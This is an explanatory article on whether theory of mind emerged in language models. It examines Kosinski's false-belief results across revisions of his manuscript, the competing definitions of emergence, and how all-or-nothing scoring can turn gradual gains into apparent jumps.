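# Did theory of mind emerge suddenly in language models? The false-belief results and the debate over emergent abilities

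## False-belief tests and the claim of 2023

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict what those others will do. A driver uses it when braking for a pedestrian who seems not to have noticed the car. Psychologists have studied the capacity mostly in young children and, since the late 1970s, in apes. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford University, tried some of the children's tests on a series of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Older models failed most of the tests, and the newest passed nearly all of them. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski suggested that the ability may have appeared without anyone building it in, as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

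Some critics doubt that the models track beliefs at all. Others question whether the ability emerged suddenly, since a test score can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually.

### Two tests of false belief

When people's beliefs are true, as they are most of the time, it is hard to tell a theory of mind from plain knowledge of the world. A child who predicts that Anna will look for her keys on the table, where the keys are, may have thought about Anna's beliefs or only about the keys. If Anna is wrong about where the keys are, these two ways of predicting give different answers. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) explain in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* that this is why research on children has centred on false belief. In a false-belief task, the reader of a story (or, with children, the listener) must predict what a character thinks or does when the character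 believes something the reader knows to be untrue.

The older of the two classic forms is the unexpected transfer task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983. Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The test question is where Maxi will look when he comes back, and the right answer is the cupboard. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues wrote a simpler version for children with autism, the Sally–Anne test. According to Bloom and German (2000), this became the standard version, and psychologists often use its name for the unexpected transfer task in general.

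The unexpected contents task uses a misleading container. A child sees a crayon box, says that it must hold crayons, opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. (An early version used a tube of Smarties, and the name has stuck.)

Three-year-olds tend to give the same wrong answer on these tests rather than guess. They say Maxi will go to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children of two and a half were wrong more than 80% of the time, that the average child reached 50% at 44 months, and that the odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with each further year. Results did not differ significantly between the two tests, or between questions about where Maxi will look, what he thinks and what he will say. As Bloom and German point out, a child who understands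 that beliefs can be false may still fail, because the task also requires following two characters, working out what one of them could not have seen, and remembering where the chocolate was as well as where it is.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At zero, it nearly always picks the most likely one.

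A language model contains a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers usually measure a model's size by how many it has. GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, had 117 million. The largest versions of its successor GPT-3 had about 175 billion by outside estimates, and OpenAI has not said how many GPT-4 has.

Training sets the model's parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters at each point to make the actual next token more probable. Minds and beliefs enter this procedure only through the text, because people often write about them. In the later stages, called post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, demonstrations of good answers or human preferences. One common method is reinforcement learning from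 human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

### Forty new stories

Because a language model continues text, Kosinski could give it a false-belief task by telling the story, stopping mid-sentence, and taking the model's next word as its answer.

In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label but cannot see inside. Kosinski followed the story with three separate prompts, resetting the model after each so it couldn't see its earlier answers. He used the first, in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, to check whether the model had the facts of the story right. GPT-3.5 (which Kosinski also calls davinci-003), then the newest model in the study, gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The second prompt was "She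 believes that the bag is full of", and the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

Kosinski thought the second prompt could give the answer away, because people rarely mention what someone believes unless the belief is odd in some way. His third prompt therefore leaves out belief and says that Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating, with the next word left for the model to fill in. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 82% and "popcorn" 14%, so it still favored the correct answer, but with much less confidence. A cue is explicit if it names the character's thought and implicit if it mentions only what the character does or says.

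The transfer stories worked the same way. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. davinci-003 answered with the box when asked what the cat jumps out of. It gave the basket a 98% probability both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

There were twenty stories of each type. The models' training text very probably included the Maxi and Smarties stories, so Kosinski had research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study write new ones. He later said that they were written in August 2021 and that the models' training data came from before September of that year, which makes it unlikely that any model had simply memorised them. Every story also had a reversed version, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. A model got credit for a task only if all six answers, three for each version, were correct. This all-or-nothing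 scoring affects the shape of the results as well as their level.

Two further checks used davinci-003 and the same two stories. In the first, Kosinski shuffled the words of each story 10,000 times and kept the prompts intact. A model that responded only to which words occur and how often should still do well. Davinci-003 produced the right pattern of answers for about 3% of the shuffled bag stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, slightly worse than picking between the two words at random. In the second check, he fed in the story one sentence at a time and tracked the model's probabilities, using a longer version of the cat story. The probability that John would look in the basket rose to 80% when John put the cat there, fell to 10% when Mark moved it while John watched, rose again when John put it back, and stayed high when Mark moved it again after John had left. A model that always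 chose the place where John last put the cat would not have shown the drop to 10%. These are good checks of the two stories, but they do not cover the other thirty-eight.

The first version of the study compared nine models. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, solved almost none of the tasks. The first of the large GPT-3 models, davinci-001, solved about 30%, as did Bloom, an openly available model of similar size. The next, davinci-002, solved 70%. Its successor, davinci-003, solved all twenty transfer tasks and seventeen of the twenty contents tasks, or 92.5% (given as 93% in the abstract and 92% in the discussion). In the abstract, Kosinski writes that models from before 2022 showed "virtually no ability" to solve the tasks. That is fair for the small models but overstated for davinci-001, which he dates to 2020.

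### How the results changed

Kosinski posted seven versions of the manuscript between February 2023 and November 2024, and the scores changed a great deal between versions. The last two had the plainer title *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. In the autumn of 2024 the study appeared in a journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

| Model, with Kosinski's date for it | February 2023 | March 2023 | August 2023 | November 2023 and PNAS 2024 |
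|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 (May 2020) | about 30% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 70% | 10% | 0% or 5% |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93% | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | not tested | not tested | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | not tested | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| What was new | first version, nine models | GPT-4 | stories revised after review; ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | stories revised again after review |

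There are two entries for davinci-002 because Kosinski reports two slightly different scores for it. In the abstract he counts it among the older models that solved no tasks, but in the body of the February 2024 manuscript he gives it 5%, or two of the forty tasks.

After reviewers asked for changes to the stories, Kosinski revised them in June and again in November 2023 to remove features that might have given away the answer. He also dropped the explicit cue, so in the final battery Sam phones a friend to say what the bag she has found is full of, and John simply goes to look for the cat.

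The larger change was the addition of true-belief controls, which are versions of the same story minimally changed so that the character's belief is correct. Without them, a model could get full marks by always answering that the character is mistaken, or by repeating the label. Each false-belief story had three controls. In the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label correctly reads "popcorn", or a cousin calls to tell her what is really in the bag and she believes it. In the cat story, John watches the move, or Mark tells him about it, or Mark takes the cat out to play and puts it back where it was. Adding a reversed version of each story makes eight, each with one question about the facts and one about the belief. A model had to answer all sixteen prompts correctly to solve one task. Kosinski remarks that this is stricter than usual practice with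 children.

Davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks with the original stories, 60% with the revised stories without controls, and 20% with the controls added. Over the same changes, GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%. GPT-4 passed one control on the popcorn story without giving the right word every time. When Sam had opened the bag before reading the label, it continued her telephone call with "popcorn" in 88.5% of 1,000 trials and with "chocolate" in the other 11.5%. In the unaltered false-belief story, it had given the right word in every trial.

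Kosinski writes in the change log that performance dropped in both rounds of revision but that the results and conclusions remained the same. That is reasonable for GPT-4 but too generous to his original claim, made in February, which rested on davinci-002 and davinci-003. By November, davinci-002's score had fallen from 70% to almost nothing and davinci-003's from 93% to 20%, below the average three-year-old in Kosinski's own comparison. Ullman (2023) had warned of something like this within weeks of the February paper, showing in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that davinci-003 got slightly altered stories wrong. Kosinski's conclusion survived because of GPT-4, which had not been publicly released when he first drew it. If theory of mind emerged anywhere in this series, the revisions made during review moved its date from 2022 to 2023.

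The harder type of task also changed between versions. In the February version, davinci-003 solved 100% of the transfer tasks and 85% of the contents tasks. In the final version, GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Little can be concluded from this reversal because the models and wordings were different, but children find the two tests about equally hard.

The comparison with children's ages is the most widely repeated part of the study and deserves the least weight. For the first version, Kosinski took his averages from a study in which five-year-olds passed 43% of the time, and on that scale davinci-003 matched nine-year-olds. In April 2023, Gilson (2023), who interviewed Kosinski for the Stanford business school's article *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, equated a score of nearly 90% with the level of a seven-year-old. The final version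 takes its averages from Wellman and colleagues and equates 75% with the level of a six-year-old. Yet the main age curve in that meta-analysis passes 74.6% at 56 months, four months before a child's fifth birthday. The children's figures are also percentages of single questions answered correctly, whereas a model had to answer sixteen questions in a row correctly to earn any credit. "As good as a six-year-old" is therefore only a loose description of a model's score. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still reports the earlier figures, 93% and the level of a nine-year-old, as Kosinski's finding.

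### The argument

Kosinski never set out his case as a formal argument. The following reconstruction draws on the successive versions of his paper and on how others have taken up his case.

1. Scores on false-belief tasks rose from near zero to a high level across successive GPT models.
2. The rise reflects a jump in ability: a sharp change in the underlying skill over a small change in scale or training.
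3. Improving language skill caused the rise.
4. Passing the tasks shows that a model tracks the beliefs of the characters.

Therefore theory of mind emerged spontaneously in language models.

The first premise has survived the revisions in outline, with GPT-4 in the place that davinci-003 used to hold.

For the third, Kosinski argues from what language contains. Stories and conversations are full of people who want, suspect and misunderstand things, so keeping track of who believes what should help a program predict the next word. His example is the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy". To understand it, a reader must keep three points of view apart and see that Akasha may in fact be unhappy. He adds that children's theory of mind goes along with their command of language, and that it develops late in people who have had little exposure to language. He could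 also find no sign that anyone had deliberately built the ability into the models, or knew how to. Other skills had emerged unplanned before; networks trained on images, for instance, had learned to tell how many objects a picture contained. These arguments make the premise plausible, but they don't measure language skill in the models he tested.

Kosinski only partly endorses the second premise. In February 2023 he wrote of a "clear progression", with performance growing as models became larger and newer, and the first scores (30, 70, 93) fit that description. In the later manuscript he describes progress within the largest GPT-3 models as gradual. He uses this gradual improvement as evidence for the third premise, since children's false-belief scores and language skills also grow together. A sudden jump would weaken this argument.

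Kosinski put it differently in conversation, telling Gilson, "Suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right." He had tried contents tasks on several early GPT models, but they did badly and he put the project aside. In January 2023 he went back to it with the latest releases. With such a long gap between tests, even gradual improvement would have looked sudden.

Some readers made stronger claims than Kosinski had. *Discover* magazine's headline, *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023), dropped his "may". *Making sense of transformer success* interpreted the results as a size threshold, with no theory of mind at all in models below 100 billion parameters. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accepted the "sudden jump in performance" but argued that such an abrupt change probably means developers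 trained or engineered the models to solve these tasks. So the second premise, which many readers consider central to Kosinski's case, can also be used as an objection to the third.

Kosinski has been more careful about the fourth premise than his first title suggests. In the February version, he writes that either the models have something like theory of mind, or they exploit regularities in language that nobody has noticed, in which case children might be exploiting them too and psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports this as the study's conclusion and calls it controversial. In the later manuscript, Kosinski grants that memory of similar stories and superficial patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, but holds that the controls make them unlikely to explain all of them.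 He leaves it to the reader to decide whether present models have a theory of mind. He also softened the abstract in the journal version (Kosinski, 2024), where he describes a "ToM-like ability" that may have arisen as an "unintended by-product" and drops the word "spontaneously" from that sentence.

Each premise could fail separately, and each failure would undermine a different part of the conclusion. If the second is false and the skill grew gradually, models might still have acquired a theory of mind that nobody planned, but it would be wrong to say that it emerged, in the sense of arriving abruptly. If the third is false because developers trained models for such tasks, the ability could still be real, but it would not be spontaneous. The fourth matters most. Without it, the table shows only growing success at a certain kind of short story, and we could learn little about minds from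 the speed of that growth.

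## What "emergent" can mean

When people say that an ability emerged, they don't always mean that it appeared abruptly. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. One is a property that a model has without explicit training for it, and another, the opposite, is a property that it learned from its training data. Five meanings matter for the false-belief results, and people who disagree about those results often have different ones in mind.

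| Sense | An ability is emergent if... | Test |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | training produced it while serving another goal | Search the training data and training goals for anything meant to teach it |
| Only in larger models | smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Give the same tasks to models that differ only in size |
| Unpredictable | extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted it | Forecast the larger model's result from the smaller ones before testing it |
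| Jump | it changes sharply over a small change in scale or training | Measure it on a continuous scale at closely spaced sizes or checkpoints |
| New internal organisation | the network has formed a few internal variables that are enough to explain and predict the behaviour | Find those variables, alter them, and see whether the behaviour changes to match |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.)

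### More is different

George Henry Lewes coined the word "emergent" in the 1870s, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), but discussions of language models usually go back to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out how large and complicated things behave.

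One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen passes between the hydrogens to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting top or bottom. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but is heavier, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule from a living thing, with about forty atoms, never flips. The same laws govern all three molecules, but the sugar can be treated as having a fixed shape.

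Nothing in that series happens suddenly. But Anderson also discussed phase transitions, which become mathematically sharp in very large systems, and wrote that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry. The essay therefore gives some support to the idea that emergence means a jump. His main point, though, was that large systems need new concepts. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it. In a 1991 article for the American Institute of Physics, he described the essay as an early manifesto for the study of how complexity develops out of simplicity.

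### The definition of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started from a definition they trace to Anderson, that emergence is when quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in behaviour. For language models they used a much narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They measured size by parameter count and by the amount of computation used in training. On a graph, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance, which they call a phase transition. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

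This is now the usual definition. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, adopts it for language models and reports more than 5,500 citations of the paper.

Wei and colleagues also write that emergent abilities "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, but this does not follow. Suppose the smallest models give a wrong answer more probability than the right one, and each doubling of model size moves the same small amount of probability from the wrong answer to the right one. Only the larger models will answer correctly, but you could predict the size at which this happens by plotting the smaller models' probabilities. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on six tasks, where the probability of the right answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, although this did not enable them to predict when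 the scores would rise.

A year later, the debate had shifted from model size to how abilities appear. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defined emergent abilities by their sharpness, meaning that they seem to appear all at once, and their unpredictability, meaning that nobody can foresee the scale at which they will appear. The paper argued that both properties can result from how researchers score the answers.

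Rogers and Luccioni have a simpler objection to sharpness: there are too few models. Developers commonly release models at around 13, 70 and 150 billion parameters, and Rogers and Luccioni expect that the rise would look smooth with more sizes in between. In the addition example, GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the jump from 8% to 80% spans a more than thirteenfold increase in size.

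*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the form of the 2022 definition but replaces model size with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average. An ability is emergent under this definition if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The change is reasonable because a small model trained on more or better text can outperform a larger one. LLaMA-13B, for instance, outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

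In symbols, a model's performance above chance is zero while its loss L is above a threshold η. Below the threshold it is f(L), which rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives a threshold in size:

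N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

So among models trained on the same amount of text, a threshold in loss would look like a threshold in size. The formula does not require a jump, because f can climb slowly from zero.

Loss is closer than size to what Kosinski had in mind, since he attributes theory of mind to improving language skill. But losses are comparable only between models trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, so they are of little use for ranking the models he tested.

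### A new internal organisation

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that almost all of this work has lost sight of Anderson's point. In complex systems research, they write, a system has emergent properties when its organisation allows a new and much shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. For example, an engineer can use pressure and a few other bulk quantities to predict how a liquid will flow, without tracking its molecules. Replacing fine detail with a few summary quantities is called coarse-graining. The change that makes coarse-graining possible may be abrupt or gradual.

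They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- a new organisation arises as the system grows;
- a new organisation arises through a rapid change, as in a phase transition;
- the system forms compressed representations and makes use of them;
- it finds new basic units for encoding regularities;
- it can use what it acquired on one task to solve different ones.

Claims of emergence need stronger evidence for language models than for crystals. A crystal's order comes from simple parts that are all alike, whereas training adjusts each of a network's parameters individually to fit an enormous body of human writing, so impressive behaviour may only reflect what was in that writing. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network as well as test scores. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues'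 list have not been tested against it.

Krakauer and colleagues give theory of mind, which they call folk psychology, as one example of a successful coarse-grained theory. People predict what someone will do from that person's beliefs and desires, without needing to know anything about neurons.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses a weaker definition, arguing that a network's abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole. The ability to recognise cats, for instance, depends on weights throughout the network, and nobody can derive it from what the individual neurons do. Rogers and Luccioni point out that this is equally true of a small network that sorts texts by sentiment. Emergence in this sense therefore cannot distinguish GPT-4's abilities from GPT-2's.

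### How the senses come apart

An ability that arises as a by-product of training can improve smoothly. Du and colleagues pretrained their models only to predict text, and the models' scores on reading comprehension, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to improved steadily from the start. On harder tests, such as MMLU, the same models scored no better than chance until the loss had fallen far enough.

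Developers can also train a model for an ability on purpose and see no benefit until the model is large. Wei and colleagues list instruction following as an emergent ability, yet developers teach it directly by further training models on tasks phrased as instructions. In one experiment, this training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only those with 68 billion or more. The change looks sudden on a graph, but the experimenters tested no sizes in between. Another team soon got similar behaviour from smaller models of a different design, so the threshold does not depend on the ability alone.

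A network may acquire a new internal organisation without getting larger. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues discuss this as a possible case of emergence, but note that a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and that there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. Conversely, they point out that a program that does nothing useful may suddenly work once the programmer adds one last loop, but that this is no reason to call its performance emergent.

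### What Kosinski meant

Kosinski hypothesizes that theory of mind does not have to be "explicitly engineered" into a system and may appear as a by-product of training it for other goals. By "spontaneously" he means that nobody taught it. He still calls earlier exposure to somewhat similar tasks "central to our argument", because he expects models to pick up the ability from stories about people with false beliefs. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), he argues more boldly that a program that predicts people's next word must model their reasoning, personality and emotions, because what they write reflects those processes.

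Rogers and Luccioni think the by-product sense is ambiguous. If it means that the training data contained nothing relevant, they know of no evidence that any language model has an emergent property. If it means only that the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then training a language model is a "very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Kosinski's claim lies between the two, since he grants that the data were there but says that nobody aimed the training at theory of mind. Learning a general ability to track beliefs from many stories would be more than discovering what was on the web.

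Kosinski expects theory of mind to emerge because language is so full of beliefs and desires. Krakauer and colleagues write that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language contains, so they would see that richness as a reason to call the result learning. The two sides disagree largely about the word "emergence", and could accept the same account of what happened in training.

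Kosinski's manuscript also uses the other senses, which helps explain why readers took different claims from it. He cites Wei and colleagues when he says that earlier abilities emerged spontaneously while models were training for other goals. Wei and colleagues mention that the tasks were not explicitly part of pretraining, but they define emergence by model size. Under the heading "The emergence of the ability to solve ToM tasks", Kosinski compares eleven models to see how the ability changes as they "grow larger and more sophisticated", but he does not claim that it jumps.

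Later, Kosinski comes close to using "emergent" in Havlík's sense. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that a computer cannot understand language either. Kosinski replies that a single neuron cannot understand language, but that networks have emergent properties that no single neuron has. He then imagines adding neurons one at a time until they form a replica of a human brain, and says that theory of mind must emerge somewhere along the way, though his test results give no evidence of where.

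*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports the claim as Kosinski intended it, about models that nobody had designed or trained for such tasks. *Making sense of transformer success* starts with the same reading, then turns to its size threshold.

### What would count as evidence

A good test of the by-product claim would use a model whose training data anyone can inspect. If it passed false-belief tasks after ordinary pretraining alone, that would support Kosinski. If models passed only after training on theory-of-mind exercises, he would be wrong. Sally–Anne stories in the training text would not refute him, since he expects them to be there. Copies of the test items, which researchers call contamination, would be a more serious problem, because the model might have memorised them and there might be no ability to explain. A third possibility is that general training to follow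 instructions brings out the ability without any exercises about beliefs. Theory of mind would then be unplanned, but better language prediction could not be the whole cause.

To show that only larger models have the ability, researchers would need to test several sizes of one model, all trained on the same text with the same procedure. The small models would have to score at chance on individual questions, and the large ones well above it. A score of zero tasks solved would not show that a small model lacks the ability, because under all-or-nothing scoring a model can answer most of the questions correctly and still score zero. Kosinski's results suggest that something besides size affects performance, because the three davinci models scored very differently although outside estimates put them all at about the same size.

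Testing whether an ability was unpredictable requires a forecast made in advance, with a stated margin of error. If the larger model scores well outside that margin, that is some evidence of emergence in this sense, though a forecast based on only a handful of smaller models may miss through noise alone. The forecast's accuracy also depends on how the forecasters prepared. Rogers and Luccioni note that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but it had chosen the evaluation beforehand and worked to make scaling predictable. On tasks without such preparation, even models trained with half the computation were sometimes poor predictors.

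The best evidence for a jump would be a continuous measure taken at many checkpoints of the same model. One such measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that a model gives to two answers. When davinci-003 gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%, the ratio was about 5.9 and its natural logarithm about 1.8. Zero means that the two answers are equally probable, and a negative number means that the wrong word is more probable. The ability would have jumped if the log-odds stayed flat for most of training and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. If they rose steadily and crossed zero along the way, only the score would have jumped. Even a real jump might not be much like a phase transition in physics. Krakauer and colleagues point out that temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" in a language model combines a great many parameters and a huge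 amount of text.

No test score can settle whether a network has a new internal organisation. Berti and colleagues would ask whether some simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether altering it changes the behaviour, and whether it explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. In the story of John's cat, researchers could look for something in the network that represents where John thinks the cat is, separately from where it really is. If they changed only that, the model's answer about where John will look should switch from the basket to the box, while its answer about where the cat is should stay the same. If they found instead that the answers depended on a loose collection of cues that varied with the kind of story, Krakauer and colleagues would have no reason to call the ability emergent, even if the scores had risen suddenly.

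## How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

In the final version of Kosinski's study, a model got credit for a task only if it answered all sixteen prompts correctly, so it could improve a great deal without solving any more tasks. The second premise, that the ability jumped, depends on scores of this kind. Using arithmetic rather than stories about beliefs, Schaeffer and colleagues showed how all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden.

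### From a falling loss to a sudden rise

They start with a family of models that differ only in size, and assume that larger models predict text better, with no jumps anywhere. For illustration they let the loss per token fall as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The exact formula doesn't matter as long as the loss falls smoothly. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It follows that

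p = e^(−loss)

so p climbs smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards 0.

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, and that the model gets credit only if all of them are right. If getting one token right makes no difference to the chance of getting the next one right, the chance of full credit is

score ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this independence assumption is false, but the curves it produces look much like the published graphs of emergent abilities.

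In the example below, the loss halves from each row to the next. Under the power law, each halving requires multiplying the model size by the same factor, say ten.

| Loss | One answer right | Five out of five right | Sixteen out of sixteen right | Average number wrong out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1% | 0% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 2% | 1.1 |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 14% | 0.6 |
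| 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 37% | 0.3 |
| 0.03125 | 97% | 86% | 61% | 0.2 |

Someone who tested only the models in the first, second and last rows, and required sixteen right answers, would get scores of 0%, 0% and 61%. The second model already gets 61% of single answers right, but the tester could easily conclude from these scores that only the largest model has the ability.

In this example, requiring more correct answers delays the rise but does not make it steeper. The column for sixteen answers is the same as the column for one answer, moved down four rows. While accuracy on single answers improves from 37% to 88%, the joint score stays at or near zero and then reaches only 14%. The long flat stretch makes the later rise look like a new ability has appeared.

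A score can also jump when there is only one answer to get right. On a multiple-choice question, a model usually gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous score Z but the benchmark reports only the probability that Z is above a threshold τ. The rise looks more sudden when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that improves slowly will then cross the threshold on nearly all of them at about the same time.

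Kosinski's scoring is all-or-nothing at two levels. A response to a prompt normally counts as correct if its first word matches the answer key, even if the model assigned that word only slightly more probability than the alternative. A task counts as solved only if the model answers every prompt correctly.

### Sums, benchmarks and handwritten digits

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the same four sizes as Kosinski's GPT-3 models. When only a completely correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace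 to correct the answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

They also made two predictions about the all-or-nothing score, and both held. First, if the small models were worse but not incapable, they should get some sums right on a longer test. With more problems, all four models scored above chance. Second, if p^L is roughly correct, accuracy should shrink by about the same factor with each extra digit in the answer.

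This is good evidence about those sums, but it comes from four models, and the last two differ 26-fold in size, so a jump could still occur between them. It is less clear that edit distance measures the ability to add. For example, a program that adds each column but never carries would answer 4,213 + 3,528 with 7,731 instead of 7,741. With one token per digit, that answer is only one token away from the correct one, even though the program cannot do addition. Partial credit may rise smoothly because models learn easier habits, such as getting the first digit right, before they learn to carry.

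Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under one of two metrics, multiple-choice grade or exact string match, which requires the whole output to be identical to the expected text.

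Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so sudden rises could have appeared under other metrics too. If BIG-Bench scored nearly everything by those two metrics, that percentage would mean little, because most abilities of any kind would appear under them. Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA, a family of Google models, avoids this problem because it keeps the task and the models fixed. They took the tasks on which LaMDA seemed to have emergent abilities by multiple-choice grade, and the sudden rises disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. For these tasks, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option.

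The experiment closest to Kosinski's scoring used images. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose with size without a sudden jump. When they instead counted a success only if a network classified every digit in a set correctly, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Nobody had previously reported sudden abilities in networks of this kind. The independence assumption is also much safer here than for sums, because the images in a set are unrelated.

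Scoring can therefore produce an apparent jump, and it probably produced many of the famous ones. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Later work has found exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token.

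### Sixteen prompts per task

The same formula, with L = 16, applies to Kosinski's final results. If a model's answers to the sixteen prompts were independent and each had the same probability p of being right, it would need p = 0.904 to solve 20% of the tasks, as davinci-003 did, and p = 0.982 to solve 75%, as GPT-4 did. A rise of 8 percentage points in prompts answered correctly would then produce a rise of 55 points in tasks solved.

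The rule hides even more variation in accuracy among the lowest-scoring models. A model that answered 70% of prompts correctly would solve only 0.3% of tasks, so it would most likely solve none of the forty. At 80%, it would solve about one on average, with roughly a one in three chance of solving none. Kosinski's report that davinci-001 solved no tasks is therefore compatible with anything from complete failure to fairly good performance on individual prompts.

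The threshold on each prompt adds to the effect. Suppose that a model's log-odds for the right word vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, and that their average rises from 0 to 2.5 in five equal steps. The share of prompts answered correctly is then 50%, 69%, 84%, 93%, 98% and 99%. The share of tasks solved, again assuming independence, is 0%, 0.3%, 6%, 33%, 69% and 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show that steady improvement can produce task scores rather like Kosinski's 0%, 5%, 20% and 75%.

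The March 2023 rule required six correct answers per task, so it hid less partial success. A model that answered 70% of the questions correctly would have solved 12% of the tasks, or about five of the forty. The smaller GPT-3 models solved almost none, which suggests that they answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly. For the four strongest GPT models, the scores of 40%, 70%, 90% and 95% correspond to per-question accuracies of about 86%, 94%, 98% and 99%.

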